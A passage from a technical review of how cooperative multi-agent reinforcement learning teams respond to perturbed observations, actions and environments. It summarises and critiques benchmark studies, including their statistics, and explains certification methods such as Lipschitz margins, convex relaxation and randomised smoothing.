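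The size of the resulting error depends on how far the enemy moves during the delay. If an enemy's position changes by 0.05 of the input scale at each step, a delay of four steps gives an error of 0.2. If the enemy stands still, the delay causes no error.

Teams trained without delays did substantially worse as the researchers increased a fixed delay. Teams trained with delayed observations also did badly in all six tasks, with win rates close to zero on the StarCraft maps 5m_vs_6m and 6h_vs_8z. These teams also performed poorly when the researchers tested them with delays of zero to two steps, because they had adapted to old information and could not use fresher information well.

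A delay also deprives an agent of information it may need, so sensitivity does not explain all of these failures. But in some settings, Fu and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost performance by training a network to reconstruct the current observation from past observations and actions. In those settings, the agents still had most of the information they needed, but the ordinary policies could not use it.

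### Missing inputs

When a sensor fails, its readings may all become zero, a change that can far exceed any of the budgets above. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) tested this by setting one agent's audio to zero for half of the time steps. The success rate fell to 30.9% for a baseline that simply joined its sensor inputs together. The study's own model kept a running estimate of the situation, so it could still predict the target's likely location when the audio disappeared.

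Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, zeroed the inputs through which StarCraft agents see certain teammates. On 8m, hiding all seven teammates from one marine means zeroing 35 inputs. They chose the inputs by estimating how much each one revealed about the teammates' actions. The game also reports zeros for units out of sight, so these altered observations could occur in the game.

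The full attack also changed some of the agents' actions, so its results do not measure the effect of missing inputs alone. It sharply reduced the win rates of teams that had trained against FGSM or the Wolfpack attack, even though they often coped well with those attacks. Lee and colleagues also disabled one or two randomly chosen units, and most teams did much worse. That result shows how much teams depend on their members rather than how sensitive they are to their inputs, but one broken robot can cause both problems at once.

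A test that removes inputs at random can miss the one the policy most depends on. *Admissable* (2026) looked for the input whose removal lowered the return most, using single simulated robots. Some policies trained with randomly missing inputs seemed to cope with many different removals but still had one severe weak point, which an average over all inputs would hide. When observations are short, removing each input in turn takes few tests, 11 for the robot Hopper and 105 for Ant. Testing every pair takes many more, 5,460 for Ant.

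Giving agents more information about one another can also create more ways for a failure to spread. In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), several drones carry a load together, and one of them fails in flight. With a policy that took the neighbouring drones' states as input, the system oscillated strongly and the failed drone repeatedly hit the ground. A policy without those inputs compensated for the failure. The drones could coordinate through the load here, so they lost little by ignoring their neighbours' states. Agents that have to agree on a target or avoid collisions may need that information.

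## Large comparisons across algorithms, tasks and perturbations

Most of these experiments applied a few perturbations to a few teams. If a team fails such a test, the cause may be the attack, its budget, the task or the team's training, and an engineer with a different team cannot tell which. A broad comparison, which tests the same trained teams under many perturbations, can show whether a team that withstands one kind of change also withstands others, and whether the choice of training algorithm matters.

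### An early comparison in StarCraft

MARLSafe is a set of three tests that Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*:

- **State test:** One FGSM step, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, changes the observations to lower the network's output for the action that the agent would have taken.
- **Reward test:** During training, the tester reverses the sign of the largest 10% of the rewards in every episode.
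- **Action test:** One agent becomes a traitor. It learns a new policy that minimises the team's reward, while its teammates keep their old policies.

The researchers ran the tests on QMIX and MAPPO teams on two maps, 2s3z and 11m, which has eleven marines on each side. The figures are the percentages of 32 games that the teams won:

| Map and algorithm | No attack | State test | Reward test | Action test |
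|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, QMIX | 97 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2s3z, MAPPO | 100 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| 11m, QMIX | 100 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 11m, MAPPO | 100 | 31 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's text reports that the win rates in the state test were below 15%, but the table shows that only QMIX's were.

Only the state test measures how sensitive trained agents are to their inputs. In the reward test, the teams learned the wrong task: damage and kills bring the largest rewards in StarCraft, so reversing the signs punished fighting, and the agents learned to run away. The action test measures how much a team depends on one member. Ten marines trained to fight eleven win almost every game, but ten marines joined by a traitor won at most 6%. A hostile member seems to hurt a team much more than a missing one, although part of the gap may arise because the teams on 11m had trained with eleven loyal members.

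MAPPO did far better than QMIX in the state test, winning 21 games on 2s3z to QMIX's 3. The agents' networks had the same structure, so the researchers suggest that the training process made the difference. The attack could also be responsible. It lowers the network's output for the chosen action but ignores the outputs for the other actions, and if all the outputs fall together, the agent's choice stays the same. This may happen more often with MAPPO, in which case a better attack would narrow the gap.

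### A comparison in four simulators

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, covers far more ground. The experiments took about 230,000 hours of computing on graphics cards, or 26 years on a single card. The researchers calculate the number of experiments as follows:

5 random seeds × 27 test settings × 18 tasks × 34 training configurations = 82,620.

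Each seed is a separate training run from a different random start. The 27 settings are one test without a perturbation, 13 tests during a perturbation and 13 tests of recovery afterwards. The researchers trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. HAPPO is a relative of MAPPO that gives each agent its own network and updates the agents one after another. The total of 82,620 is only a rough guide to the size of the study, because the product has no factor for the three algorithms and the options that the researchers list come to 24 configurations for MADDPG, 23 for MAPPO and 22 for HAPPO.

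| Environment | Tasks | What the agents do | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | Two hands push, turn, stack, throw or catch objects | About 80 |
| Quadrotors | 6 | Drones fly to their goals or swap places without colliding | About 1,600 |
| Traffic | 3 | Signals control a grid of 25 junctions, or vehicles in a line keep their distance | About 1,000 |
| Voltage | 3 | 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters keep a power grid within its voltage limits | About 200 |

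Every run in what the researchers call "real-world environments" took place in a simulator. The hands and drones are models of real machines, and the voltage tasks use public data from power grids. The traffic signals are on an artificial grid. The traffic software also includes a model of 28 junctions in Monaco, but the researchers left it out because its agents differ in their inputs and actions.

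Six of the 13 perturbations alter observations. They use Gaussian noise, a white-box search for the change that shifts the agent's action probabilities most, or an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers applied each method to all the agents with ε = 0.1 and to one agent with ε = 0.2.

Another six replace an agent's action with one from a random policy, the worst action according to its own network, or one chosen by a trained adversary. Here ε is the probability of replacement. It is again 0.1 when all agents are perturbed and 0.2 when only one is, although the appendix gives a probability of 1 when a trained adversary controls a single agent.

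The last perturbation changes the environment. The researchers drew 50 random versions of each task and kept the worst result. Some versions had larger obstacles or higher electricity demand. Others changed the penalty for a collision, which alters a team's score even if the team behaves as before.

### Robustness and resilience

A team can do badly during a perturbation and recover quickly, or cope with the perturbation and then fail to recover. The study measures the two abilities separately:

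- J_robust(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ], starting from a normal state s₀, with the perturbation u active
- J_resilience(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ for t ≥ t_u ], starting from the perturbed state s_u, with u switched off

Here π is the team's joint policy, E is an average over perturbations and starting states, and s_u is the state the team has reached by time t_u under the perturbation.

Two of the drone tasks show that a team can have one of these abilities without the other. In one, two drones had separate goals, and the researchers applied the white-box search to both drones' observations. The drones reached the right area but drifted away from their exact goals. Once the perturbation stopped, they flew to the goals without difficulty, so this team was resilient but not robust.

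In the other task, two drones had to reach a shared goal among obstacles. They still reached it when the researchers added more and larger obstacles, so they were robust to that change. The recovery test then started them close to the goal. One accelerated too hard and overshot, and neither could settle at the goal afterwards, so the team was not resilient. The study's appendix swaps the labels "robust" and "resilient", but the behaviour it describes fits the definitions only as the labels are used here.

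The drones in the second example probably started their recovery near the goal because they had coped well with the obstacles. Each team's recovery test begins wherever the perturbation left it, so teams face different tests, and a team that resists a perturbation well usually starts from a better position. The resilience score also does not measure how long recovery takes.

The robustness score is the team's return during the perturbation, not the share of its normal return that it keeps. Suppose one team's return falls from 100 to 80 and another's from 60 to 57. The first team gets the higher score, although it lost 20% of its return and the second lost 5%. The first team is the better choice for an operator who wants the highest return under the perturbation, but the score doesn't show that the second team is less sensitive to it.

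### Whether good teams are also robust

Engineers usually tune a team to perform well without perturbations, which the researchers call cooperation. To find out whether this also makes teams robust, the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between teams' returns with and without perturbations. They first put returns from different tasks on a common scale by subtracting each task's mean return and dividing by its standard deviation.

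The correlation was high for mild perturbations and fell roughly linearly as the damage grew, with r = 0.85 for robustness and r = 0.76 for resilience. These r values describe how regularly the correlation falls with damage, not how closely cooperation and robustness are related.

Some of this pattern follows from the way the study defines robustness. If a perturbation has no effect, the perturbed returns equal the normal returns and their correlation is 1. If a perturbation makes every team fail, all the returns lie close together near the bottom of the scale, and chance largely determines their order. The correlation is therefore likely to fall as perturbations become more severe. A team's normal return is still a poor guide to its return under a severe perturbation.

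The pattern was less clear for changed actions, where the linear correlation for robustness was r = 0.37 and could easily be due to chance. The correlation rose to 0.69 after the researchers removed MADDPG, but removing an algorithm because it does not fit makes the result less convincing. For changes to the environment, r was 0.99 but still not statistically significant, as one would expect if the line was fitted to only three points, one for each algorithm.

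### Whether robustness carries over

The researchers also asked whether teams that do well under one perturbation do well under another. They compared the 13 perturbations in pairs and found lower correlations between perturbations of different kinds (observation, action and environment) than between those of the same kind. The difference was significant for both robustness, F(2, 153) = 9.53, and resilience, F(2, 153) = 14.51. F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and a large value is unlikely to arise by chance.

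The numbers in brackets imply 156 correlations, but 13 perturbations form only 78 pairs. The test therefore seems to have counted every pair twice, which roughly doubles F. Counting each pair once would give an F of about 4.7 for robustness and 7.1 for resilience, with p-values of about 0.01 and 0.002. The finding still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than the study reports.

In MARLSafe, too, the MAPPO team on 2s3z won two-thirds of its games with altered observations but none with a traitor. A test of one kind of perturbation therefore cannot replace a test of another. The test shows only that the correlations between kinds are lower, so it does not support the study's description of the kinds as "uncorrelated".

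The study also claims that robustness to a small change for all agents does not carry over to a larger change for one, but the evidence for this is weaker. The values of F were 4.36 for robustness and 7.00 for resilience, and the test seems to have used 144 correlations from 12 perturbations. That total includes every pair twice, plus each perturbation's correlation with itself, which is always 1. Correcting only for the double counting reduces F to about 2.1 and 3.5, neither of which meets the usual standard of significance.

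The comparison also varies both the number of perturbed agents and the size of the perturbation, because ε was 0.1 when all agents were perturbed and 0.2 when only one was. A low correlation between the two tests could come from the difference in ε instead of the number of perturbed agents. Tests with the same ε for one agent, several agents and all agents would separate the two effects.

### Which algorithms cope better

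*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found no algorithm significantly more robust or resilient overall. It reports that MAPPO and HAPPO held up better when observations were changed, and MADDPG when actions were changed, but gives no test statistic for either difference.

The researchers' explanation for MADDPG is plausible. MADDPG adds random noise to its actions throughout training, so its agents keep experiencing the results of slightly wrong actions. MAPPO and HAPPO also explore early in training, but their policies become nearly deterministic as training continues.

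Their explanation for MAPPO and HAPPO is less convincing. They credit the central critic, but MADDPG also trains with central critics, so this feature alone cannot explain the difference. Other differences between the algorithms could explain it, such as MADDPG's use of stored experience in training or the clipping rule in MAPPO and HAPPO.

Choosing an algorithm may also matter less than choosing its settings. In nine of the 18 tasks, changing a single setting affected the results more than changing the algorithm did.

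### The effect of training settings

Engineers fix many settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. The researchers began with a default configuration and changed one setting at a time. They reported these general preferences:

| Setting | What it does | Better choice | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic learning rate | Sets how far each update moves the critic's weights | Higher than the actor's | 10.02 |
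| GAE (generalised advantage estimation) | Judges an action by combining the rewards that followed with the critic's predictions over many steps | Off | 7.44 |
| Parameter sharing | Gives all the agents one network | Off | 7.01 |
| Exploration | Rewards MAPPO and HAPPO agents for varying their actions | More | 6.64 |
| Leaky ReLU | Lets a small part of a negative signal through each unit of the network, where the ordinary ReLU blocks it | On | 6.31 |
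| Early stopping | Keeps the best version of the team from training instead of the last | On | 6.16 |
| PopArt | Rescales the critic's targets as the returns grow or shrink | Off | 4.84 |

The last column gives the result of a paired t-test, which compares the same tasks with and without the change. A larger t means the difference is less likely to have arisen by chance. Each test used either 162 pairs, which matches 18 tasks × 3 measures × 3 algorithms, or 108 pairs, which matches the same calculation with 2 algorithms, for settings that MADDPG does not have. The researchers therefore seem to have counted the cooperation, robustness and resilience of the same team as three separate results.

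Pooling the three measures exaggerates the amount of evidence because they often rise and fall together. If only a third of the pairs were independent, each t-statistic would shrink by a factor of about 1.7, but the smallest would still be 2.8, so chance is unlikely to explain any of these preferences. However, pooling also hides which measures improved, so a setting could score well by raising the normal return without improving robustness. The test of parameter sharing is also puzzling because its 162 pairs require results from all three algorithms, yet the researchers state that HAPPO cannot share parameters.

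Three of the preferences go against common practice, so the researchers checked them with MAPPO in familiar benchmarks, without perturbations. These are the average returns:

| Task | Default | Without GAE | Without PopArt | Without parameter sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3m | 18.6 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 28.7 | 28.1 | 28.8 | 25.2 |
| Ant, four agents | 12,256 | 8,253 | 8,716 | 17,261 |
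| HalfCheetah, six agents | 19,273 | 6,629 | 8,876 | 28,280 |

Parameter sharing helped in StarCraft, where many units do the same job, and in the main study's traffic tasks, where the agents are alike. It hurt performance in the robot tasks, where the joints do different jobs. Turning GAE off reduced the HalfCheetah team's return by two-thirds. The researchers think GAE works well when rewards are steady, as they are for a running robot, and badly when rewards vary unpredictably, as they do for the robot hands. Engineers should therefore test these settings on their own task.

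The preferences for turning GAE off and for Leaky ReLU also became doubtful when the researchers combined the best settings for each task. They used a regression to check whether a setting's individual benefit predicted the benefit of the combination. The coefficients were negative for turning GAE off (−0.57) and for Leaky ReLU (−0.24), but positive for turning PopArt off (2.05) and for a faster critic (0.78).

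A faster critic has the most consistent support. A critic that learns quickly can keep its estimates accurate as the policy changes.

The test of early stopping has a different problem, which is that the researchers used the same evaluations to choose a version of the team and to measure its gains. Early stopping usually means ending training when performance on separate data stops improving. Here, the researchers evaluated the team throughout training and kept the version with the highest sum of cooperation, robustness and resilience, so its sum could not be lower than the last version's. The average gains were 2.85% in cooperation, 13.62% in robustness and 2.48% in resilience, but some of this may be due to chance. A fair measurement would require testing the saved version again in new episodes. The method is still sensible, because robustness can keep changing after the normal return has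 levelled off.

### How much tuning helped

With the best settings for each task, cooperation improved by an average of 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. The researchers measured the effects of individual settings with the following formula, and presumably used it here as well:

change = (R_new − R_default) / (R_default − R_untrained).

The percentage improvement is calculated by dividing the tuned team's gain over the default team by the amount the default team learned, not by its whole return. Suppose an untrained team collects 100 points, the default team 120 and the tuned team 130.5. The improvement is 10.5 / 20, or about 52%, although the return rose by less than 9%. When the default team has learned little, the percentages become very large, which may be why changing one setting could alter the robustness score by as much as 1,123%. To limit the influence of such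 cases, the researchers moved the most extreme values closer to the rest.

Robustness improved less than cooperation did, so the reported gain in robustness does not mean that the teams became less sensitive. Suppose the default team scores 100 points above the untrained level normally and 50 under a perturbation. Improvements of 52.60% and 34.78% raise these scores to 152.6 and 67.4. The tuned team does better in both conditions, but it keeps only 44% of its normal score under the perturbation, compared with 50% before. This calculation is rough because the two improvements are averages over different tasks.

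The reported gains are probably too high as well, because the researchers chose the settings using the same three measures they used to report the gains, and they describe no separate test runs. Choosing the best of many noisy results favours lucky ones. Suppose 23 configurations are equally good and results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An average over five seeds then has a standard error of about 9 points, and the best of the 23 averages will typically look about 17 points better than the rest by luck alone.

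Some evidence suggests that the gains are not all luck. The researchers used the settings they had chosen for ordinary teams to train new teams with ERNIE, a method for making teams tolerate perturbations. Compared with ERNIE under the default settings, cooperation improved by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%. This is closer to an independent test because the researchers did not use these teams to choose the settings. But the tasks were the same, so the result does not show that the settings would help on a new task.

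### Broader benchmarks

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides software for adding perturbations to observations, rewards, actions and environments in more than 60 tasks. Twelve of these tasks come from multi-agent MuJoCo, and the paper reports results for one of them, the two-agent HalfCheetah. The researchers trained agents on this task with MAPPO and with IPPO, in which each agent learns independently, and added noise to the observations, actions or rewards.

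Returns fell under all three kinds of noise, but less when the noise reached only some of the agents. The noise was present during training, so the results combine its effect on learning the task with its tendency to mislead a team that has already learned it. On single-agent HalfCheetah, Gu and colleagues also tested policies trained without noise, which deteriorated especially quickly.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark, but its algorithm comparison covers only single-agent algorithms. It tested them under 273 perturbation configurations and scored each task on a scale from 0 to 100 set by two fixed reference returns. Algorithms designed for robustness beat ordinary ones by 10.3 points under the mildest perturbations and by 5.1 under the most severe.

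The kind of change an algorithm was designed to handle did not reliably predict its strengths. ATLA-SA-PPO trains against an adversary that alters observations, but it had the best results for altered actions as well as altered observations. This is compatible with the finding that robustness does not carry over from one kind of change to another, because one method can do well in both tests even when the correlation across many teams is low.

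Chen and colleagues also combined several changes, such as a delay, an outside force and altered physics. Even the strongest algorithms then fell below half their normal scores, and each combination did more harm than any single change in it. The 82,620-run study applied its perturbations one at a time, so its results may underestimate the harm when several things go wrong together.

### Teams compared with single controllers

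None of these benchmarks shows whether a team is more sensitive than a single controller doing the same job. Multi-agent MuJoCo would allow a fair test, because the same robot can be run by one controller for all its joints or by a separate agent for each joint. Gu and colleagues tested both versions of HalfCheetah, but they trained them with different algorithms and did not set out to compare the two. None of the other studies described here makes a controlled comparison either.

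In principle, dividing a controller into agents does not make it more sensitive. Suppose a single controller turns the observation o into a joint action F(o) = (F₁(o), …, Fₙ(o)). A team can produce the same actions if every agent i receives all of o and computes Fᵢ(o). If the same error δ reaches every agent, the team's actions change in the same way as the single controller's.

The difference appears when agents receive different errors. Let L be the harm that a joint action causes. Then

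max L(F₁(o + δ₁), …, Fₙ(o + δₙ)) ≥ max L(F₁(o + δ), …, Fₙ(o + δ)),

where every error stays within the same budget. The left side is at least as large because an attacker who can choose a separate error for each agent can also choose the same one for all.

Suppose a robot stays upright as long as its two legs push equally hard, and each leg's force rises by half the error in its reading. If both legs receive an error of 0.1, both forces rise by 0.05 and the robot stays balanced. If one leg receives an error of 0.1 and the other −0.1, the forces differ by 0.1 and the robot may tip. Andam and colleagues' Misalign attack exploits disagreements of this kind. These disagreements cannot arise in a single controller that uses one reading for both legs.

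Unlike this ideal team, real teams also usually have agents that see only part of the situation. This can limit the damage, since an error in one agent's observation directly affects only that agent's action, but it can also make the damage worse, because teammates may lack the information to correct the mistake. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how this happens when robots cross a shared grid. A small change to one robot's input often changes its move, the robot blocks a neighbour, and the whole team jams.

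A central planner with a view of the whole grid might send the other robots around the blockage, but a single error in its map could misdirect all of them. To find out which arrangement is more sensitive, researchers would have to train both on the same task until they had similar returns without errors, then apply the same errors to the same sensors. They would also have to test shared and separate errors, because the answer may depend on whether the agents use the same sensors.

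## What can be proved about sensitivity

A proof, unlike an attack, covers every perturbation within a stated budget, as long as its assumptions hold. Some theoretical results concern the best any team could do against an adversary who controls its observations. The others concern particular trained networks and give budgets that can be compared with those in the experiments.

### A game against an adversary who controls the observations

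Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, define a state-adversarial Markov game. Several agents share a reward r(s, a), and each agent has its own adversary. At every time step:

1. Adversary i sees the true state s and picks a state ρⁱ to show to agent i. It must choose from a permitted set, which always includes s itself.
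2. Agent i sees only ρⁱ and draws its action from its policy πⁱ(ρⁱ).
3. The team receives r(s, a), and the world moves on from the true state s.

The agents try to maximise the expected discounted return, and the adversaries try to minimise it. The permitted set acts as the perturbation budget and could contain, for example, every state within ε of the true one.

Agents in a Dec-POMDP also receive imperfect observations, but the error probabilities are fixed. In the new game, the adversaries can adapt their strategy to the team's policy. If they had to commit to one strategy, the game would become a Dec-POMDP and the agents could learn to allow for the errors.

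### Why the best ordinary policy can be the worst under attack

Han and colleagues give an example with two agents, two actions and two states. In state 1, the team earns a point and moves to state 2 if the agents choose the same action. Otherwise, it earns nothing and stays. In state 2, the team earns a point and stays if the agents choose different actions. Otherwise, it earns nothing and moves to state 1. The discount factor is 0.99, so a point at every step is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversaries can show either state at any time.

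| Policy | Accurate observations, start in state 1 | Accurate observations, start in state 2 | Worst case, start in state 1 | Worst case, start in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action on seeing state 1, different actions on seeing state 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always different actions | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always the same action | 50.25 | 49.75 | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Random actions | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

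The policy in the top row is perfect when the observations are accurate. The adversaries defeat it by swapping the observations of the two states. In state 1 the agents see state 2, choose different actions and earn nothing, and in state 2 they see state 1, choose the same action and earn nothing. The other three policies ignore the observations, so the adversaries cannot affect them.

No policy is best from both starting states. To earn 100 from state 2, the agents must choose different actions from each other whatever they see. They will then also choose different actions in state 1, where doing so earns nothing and even random actions would earn 50.

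Han and colleagues therefore propose a different goal, which they call a robust agent policy. It maximises the worst-case return averaged over the starting states:

max over π of Σ Pr(s₀) · min over χ of V(s₀; π, χ),

where χ is the adversaries' strategy and V is the expected return. They prove that such a policy always exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite. In the example, if the game always starts in state 2, the robust policy is always to choose different actions. If both starts are equally likely, all three policies that ignore the observations average 50. The designers of a team must therefore decide how much each starting situation matters, because they may not be able to protect all of them fully.

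The example is harsher than most real cases, because the adversaries can make either state look like the other. Its agents also have no memory. If they could remember and knew that the game started in state 1, they could choose the same action as each other once and different actions after that, and collect the full 100 without using any observations. Recurrent agents can in principle learn such a sequence, so the result does not show that every real team faces the same trade-off.

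### When an equilibrium exists

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The players here are the agents and their adversaries. Han and colleagues prove that each state, taken separately, has an equilibrium. But the equilibria for different states may require conflicting behaviour, so the game as a whole may not have one. *RoMFAC* (2022), which defines a similar game, also notes that an equilibrium may not exist.

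He and colleagues proved in 2023 that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) restates this result. According to Han and colleagues, the proof requires each adversary to use a one-to-one mapping, so it never shows the same false state for two different true ones. Such an adversary relabels the states without destroying information, as many real errors do. A camera in fog, for example, may give the same reading for an empty road and a distant car.

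These theorems concern ideal policies in finite games. An engineer has to examine a particular trained network to learn whether it will keep its action when its inputs change slightly.

### The margin that protects an action

Suppose a QMIX agent's network gives action a₀ the highest value, and its lead over the next-best action is m. Suppose also that a perturbation of size up to ε can move each action's value by at most Lε. The constant L, called a Lipschitz constant, limits how steeply the network's outputs can change. For any other action b,

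- Q(o + δ, a₀) ≥ Q(o, a₀) − Lε
- Q(o + δ, b) ≤ Q(o, b) + Lε.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

Q(o + δ, a₀) − Q(o + δ, b) ≥ m − 2Lε.

Each value can change by at most Lε, so the action cannot change if its lead m is greater than 2Lε, that is, if ε < m / (2L). For example, if the two values are 1.0 and 0.6 and L = 2, the lead is 0.4 and the action cannot change for any ε below 0.1. At ε = 0.08, the higher value can fall to 0.84 and the lower can rise to 0.76, so their order stays the same. At ε = 0.12, the limits are 0.76 and 0.84, and the guarantee no longer holds. The action may still stay the same, because one perturbation may not be able to push both values to their limits.

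The guarantee also holds when the agent sees only the altered observation. The true observation lies within ε of the altered one, so if the agent's margin at the altered observation exceeds 2Lε, it would have chosen the same action on the true one. An agent could therefore check its margin while running and switch to a simple fallback rule when the margin is too small.

A recurrent agent needs a larger margin because earlier perturbations may have altered its internal state. If that state is off by up to η and the values change by at most Lₕ per unit of error, the condition becomes m > 2(Lε + Lₕη). With Lₕ = 1 and η = 0.1, the safe budget in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.05. A proof that covers only one time step and assumes the internal state is correct can therefore overstate the safe budget for a whole episode.

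The continuous actions of MADDPG agents have no such margin, and the same constant can only limit their shift to Lε.

### Bounding what a network can do

The simplest way to find L is to work layer by layer. Under an L-infinity budget, a layer can amplify the largest change by at most the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one of its units. ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, do not amplify changes. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a valid L, but usually a very large one. Three layers with a limit of 5 each give L = 125, and a lead of 0.4 then protects the action only up to ε = 0.0016. The real network may be much less sensitive, because the changes that one layer amplifies most rarely produce the changes that the next layer amplifies most. ERNIE, one of the training methods in the large comparison, therefore tries to make the policy smoother.

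Convex relaxation gives tighter limits. It replaces each ReLU unit with a simpler shape that contains every output the unit could produce. If the unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the relaxed output x must satisfy

x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 2, for instance, an input of 0 gives a true output of 0, but the relaxation allows anything from 0 to 0.67. Because all the conditions are now linear, a computer can efficiently find the relaxed network's lowest output, and the true network's output can never be lower. To certify the action a₀, an engineer would compute its lowest possible lead over each other action in this way. If all these leads are positive, no perturbation within the budget can change the action.

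The relaxation can overestimate the possible harm, while an attack such as PGD can underestimate it, so the true worst case lies between the two estimates.

*ROMAX* (Sun, Kim and How, 2021) brought convex relaxation to MADDPG teams. It bounds the critic's estimate of an agent's value when the other agents' actions change by up to 0.1. It assumes that observations stay accurate and leaves perturbed observations to future work. Because the critic's estimate may be wrong, the bound does not apply to the return that the agent will actually collect.

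ROMAX uses the bound in training so that each agent learns to do well even if the others act differently. In a chase with three predators and one prey, each prey was tested against predators from three training methods. The prey's summed reward per step was −1.17 when trained with ROMAX and −2.36 when trained with MADDPG. Training with ROMAX took only about 8% longer per iteration. This is evidence that relaxation is fast enough to use with small teams, but it does not give a certified limit on how much the agents' observations can change.

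### Certification by random noise

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used randomised smoothing to certify observations. At each step, they made 10,000 copies of an agent's observation, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and passed them through the network. The agent took the action that the network chose most often.

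A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. Most of the shifted cloud overlaps the original one, so the vote cannot change much. Suppose the leading action wins at least a share p_A of the votes and every other action wins at most p_B. The winner then stays the same for any perturbation with an L2 size up to

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.128.

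The proof treats the network as a black box, so its size and structure do not matter. The shares are estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. It also covers only the smoothed agent, so it does not apply if the engineers certify that agent and then deploy the original network to save computing time.

Mu and colleagues tested QMIX and VDN teams in two grid tasks, Checkers with two agents and Switch with four. The table gives the certified L2 budget at each noise level, followed by the guaranteed team return in brackets:

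| Team | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.06 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, VDN | 0.012 (79.8) | 0.022 (79.8) | 0.031 (79.8) |
| Checkers, QMIX | 0.014 (20.0) | 0.037 (20.0) | 0.038 (20.0) |
| Switch, VDN | 0.015 (19.4) | 0.284 as printed (14.4) | 0.036 (14.0) |
| Switch, QMIX | 0.017 (−20) | 0.023 (−20) | 0.038 (−20) |

The figure of 0.284 must be a misprint, probably for 0.0284, because the largest possible budget at σ = 0.06 is about 0.2. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the 99% lower confidence bound on p_A is only about 0.9995, which limits the budget to about 3.3σ.

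The other budgets are 0.3 to 0.6 times σ, far below this ceiling. They correspond to vote shares of roughly 62% to 73%, so at their weakest moments the agents were close to undecided under noise. PGD attacks never pushed the return below the guaranteed value, and in 10 of the 12 tests the return exactly equalled that value. A guaranteed return can still be poor, as it was for the QMIX team in Switch, at −20.

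More noise raises the maximum budget but makes it harder for the agents to act well. In Switch, the VDN team's guaranteed return fell from 19.4 to 14.0 as the noise level σ rose.

### What team size costs

If each agent's certificate is correct with probability 0.99 and the errors are independent, all the certificates in a team of 27 are correct with probability 0.99²⁷, or about 0.76. Even without independence, the probability is at least 1 − 27 × 0.01 = 0.73. Over 100 time steps there are 2,700 certificates, and if all their errors are independent, at least one is almost certainly wrong.

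The standard remedy is to compute each certificate at a higher confidence level. To keep the total risk at 1%, each of the 2,700 may have an error probability of only 0.01 / 2,700, or about four in a million. This reduces the budgets only slightly. When all 10,000 copies agree, the largest possible budget falls from about 3.3σ to 3.0σ. For an agent whose leading action wins about 65% of the votes, the budget shrinks by less than a tenth.

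Mu and colleagues considered this correction too cautious and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. It limits the expected share of wrong certificates among those issued, which is a weaker guarantee than all of them being right. They also multiplied each agent's p-value, which measures how easily chance could explain its winning vote, by the agent's importance to the team. Importance is the drop in the team's estimated value when the agent acts differently.

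This adjustment weakens the statistical guarantee, because multiplying a p-value by a number below 1 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The importance score also depends on the units of the reward. If the designers multiplied every reward by ten, the scores would be ten times as large and some certificates could disappear, even though the agents would behave as before.

A more basic problem with larger teams is that the least robust agent limits the guarantee for the whole team. In Checkers, one of the two VDN agents had a much higher certified budget than the other, but a guarantee for the joint action has to use the lower one. The more agents a team has, the more likely it is that at least one of them is nearly tied between two actions at any given moment.

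### From safe actions to a safe return

If no perturbation can change any agent's action at any step, the team behaves exactly as it would without perturbations and gets the same return. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a changed action often doesn't lower the return.

Mu and colleagues therefore search through the possible episodes. When they cannot certify an agent's leading action, they follow two versions of the episode, one with that action and one with the runner-up. Each later action they cannot certify creates another branch. The guaranteed return is the lowest return at the end of any branch. If rewards are never negative, the search can abandon a branch as soon as the reward accumulated along it exceeds the lowest final return found so far.

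The number of branches can grow quickly. If two agents' actions are in doubt at each of ten steps, there are 2²⁰ branches, about a million. The method therefore suits small teams and short episodes, or agents whose actions are rarely in doubt. It also follows only one outcome for each joint action, so an environment with random events would need many more branches.

### Checking every situation a team can reach

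Model checking, a method from software verification, calculates the exact probability of an event, such as a collision, from a complete mathematical model of a system. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, ICAPS 2023) applies it to trained teams.

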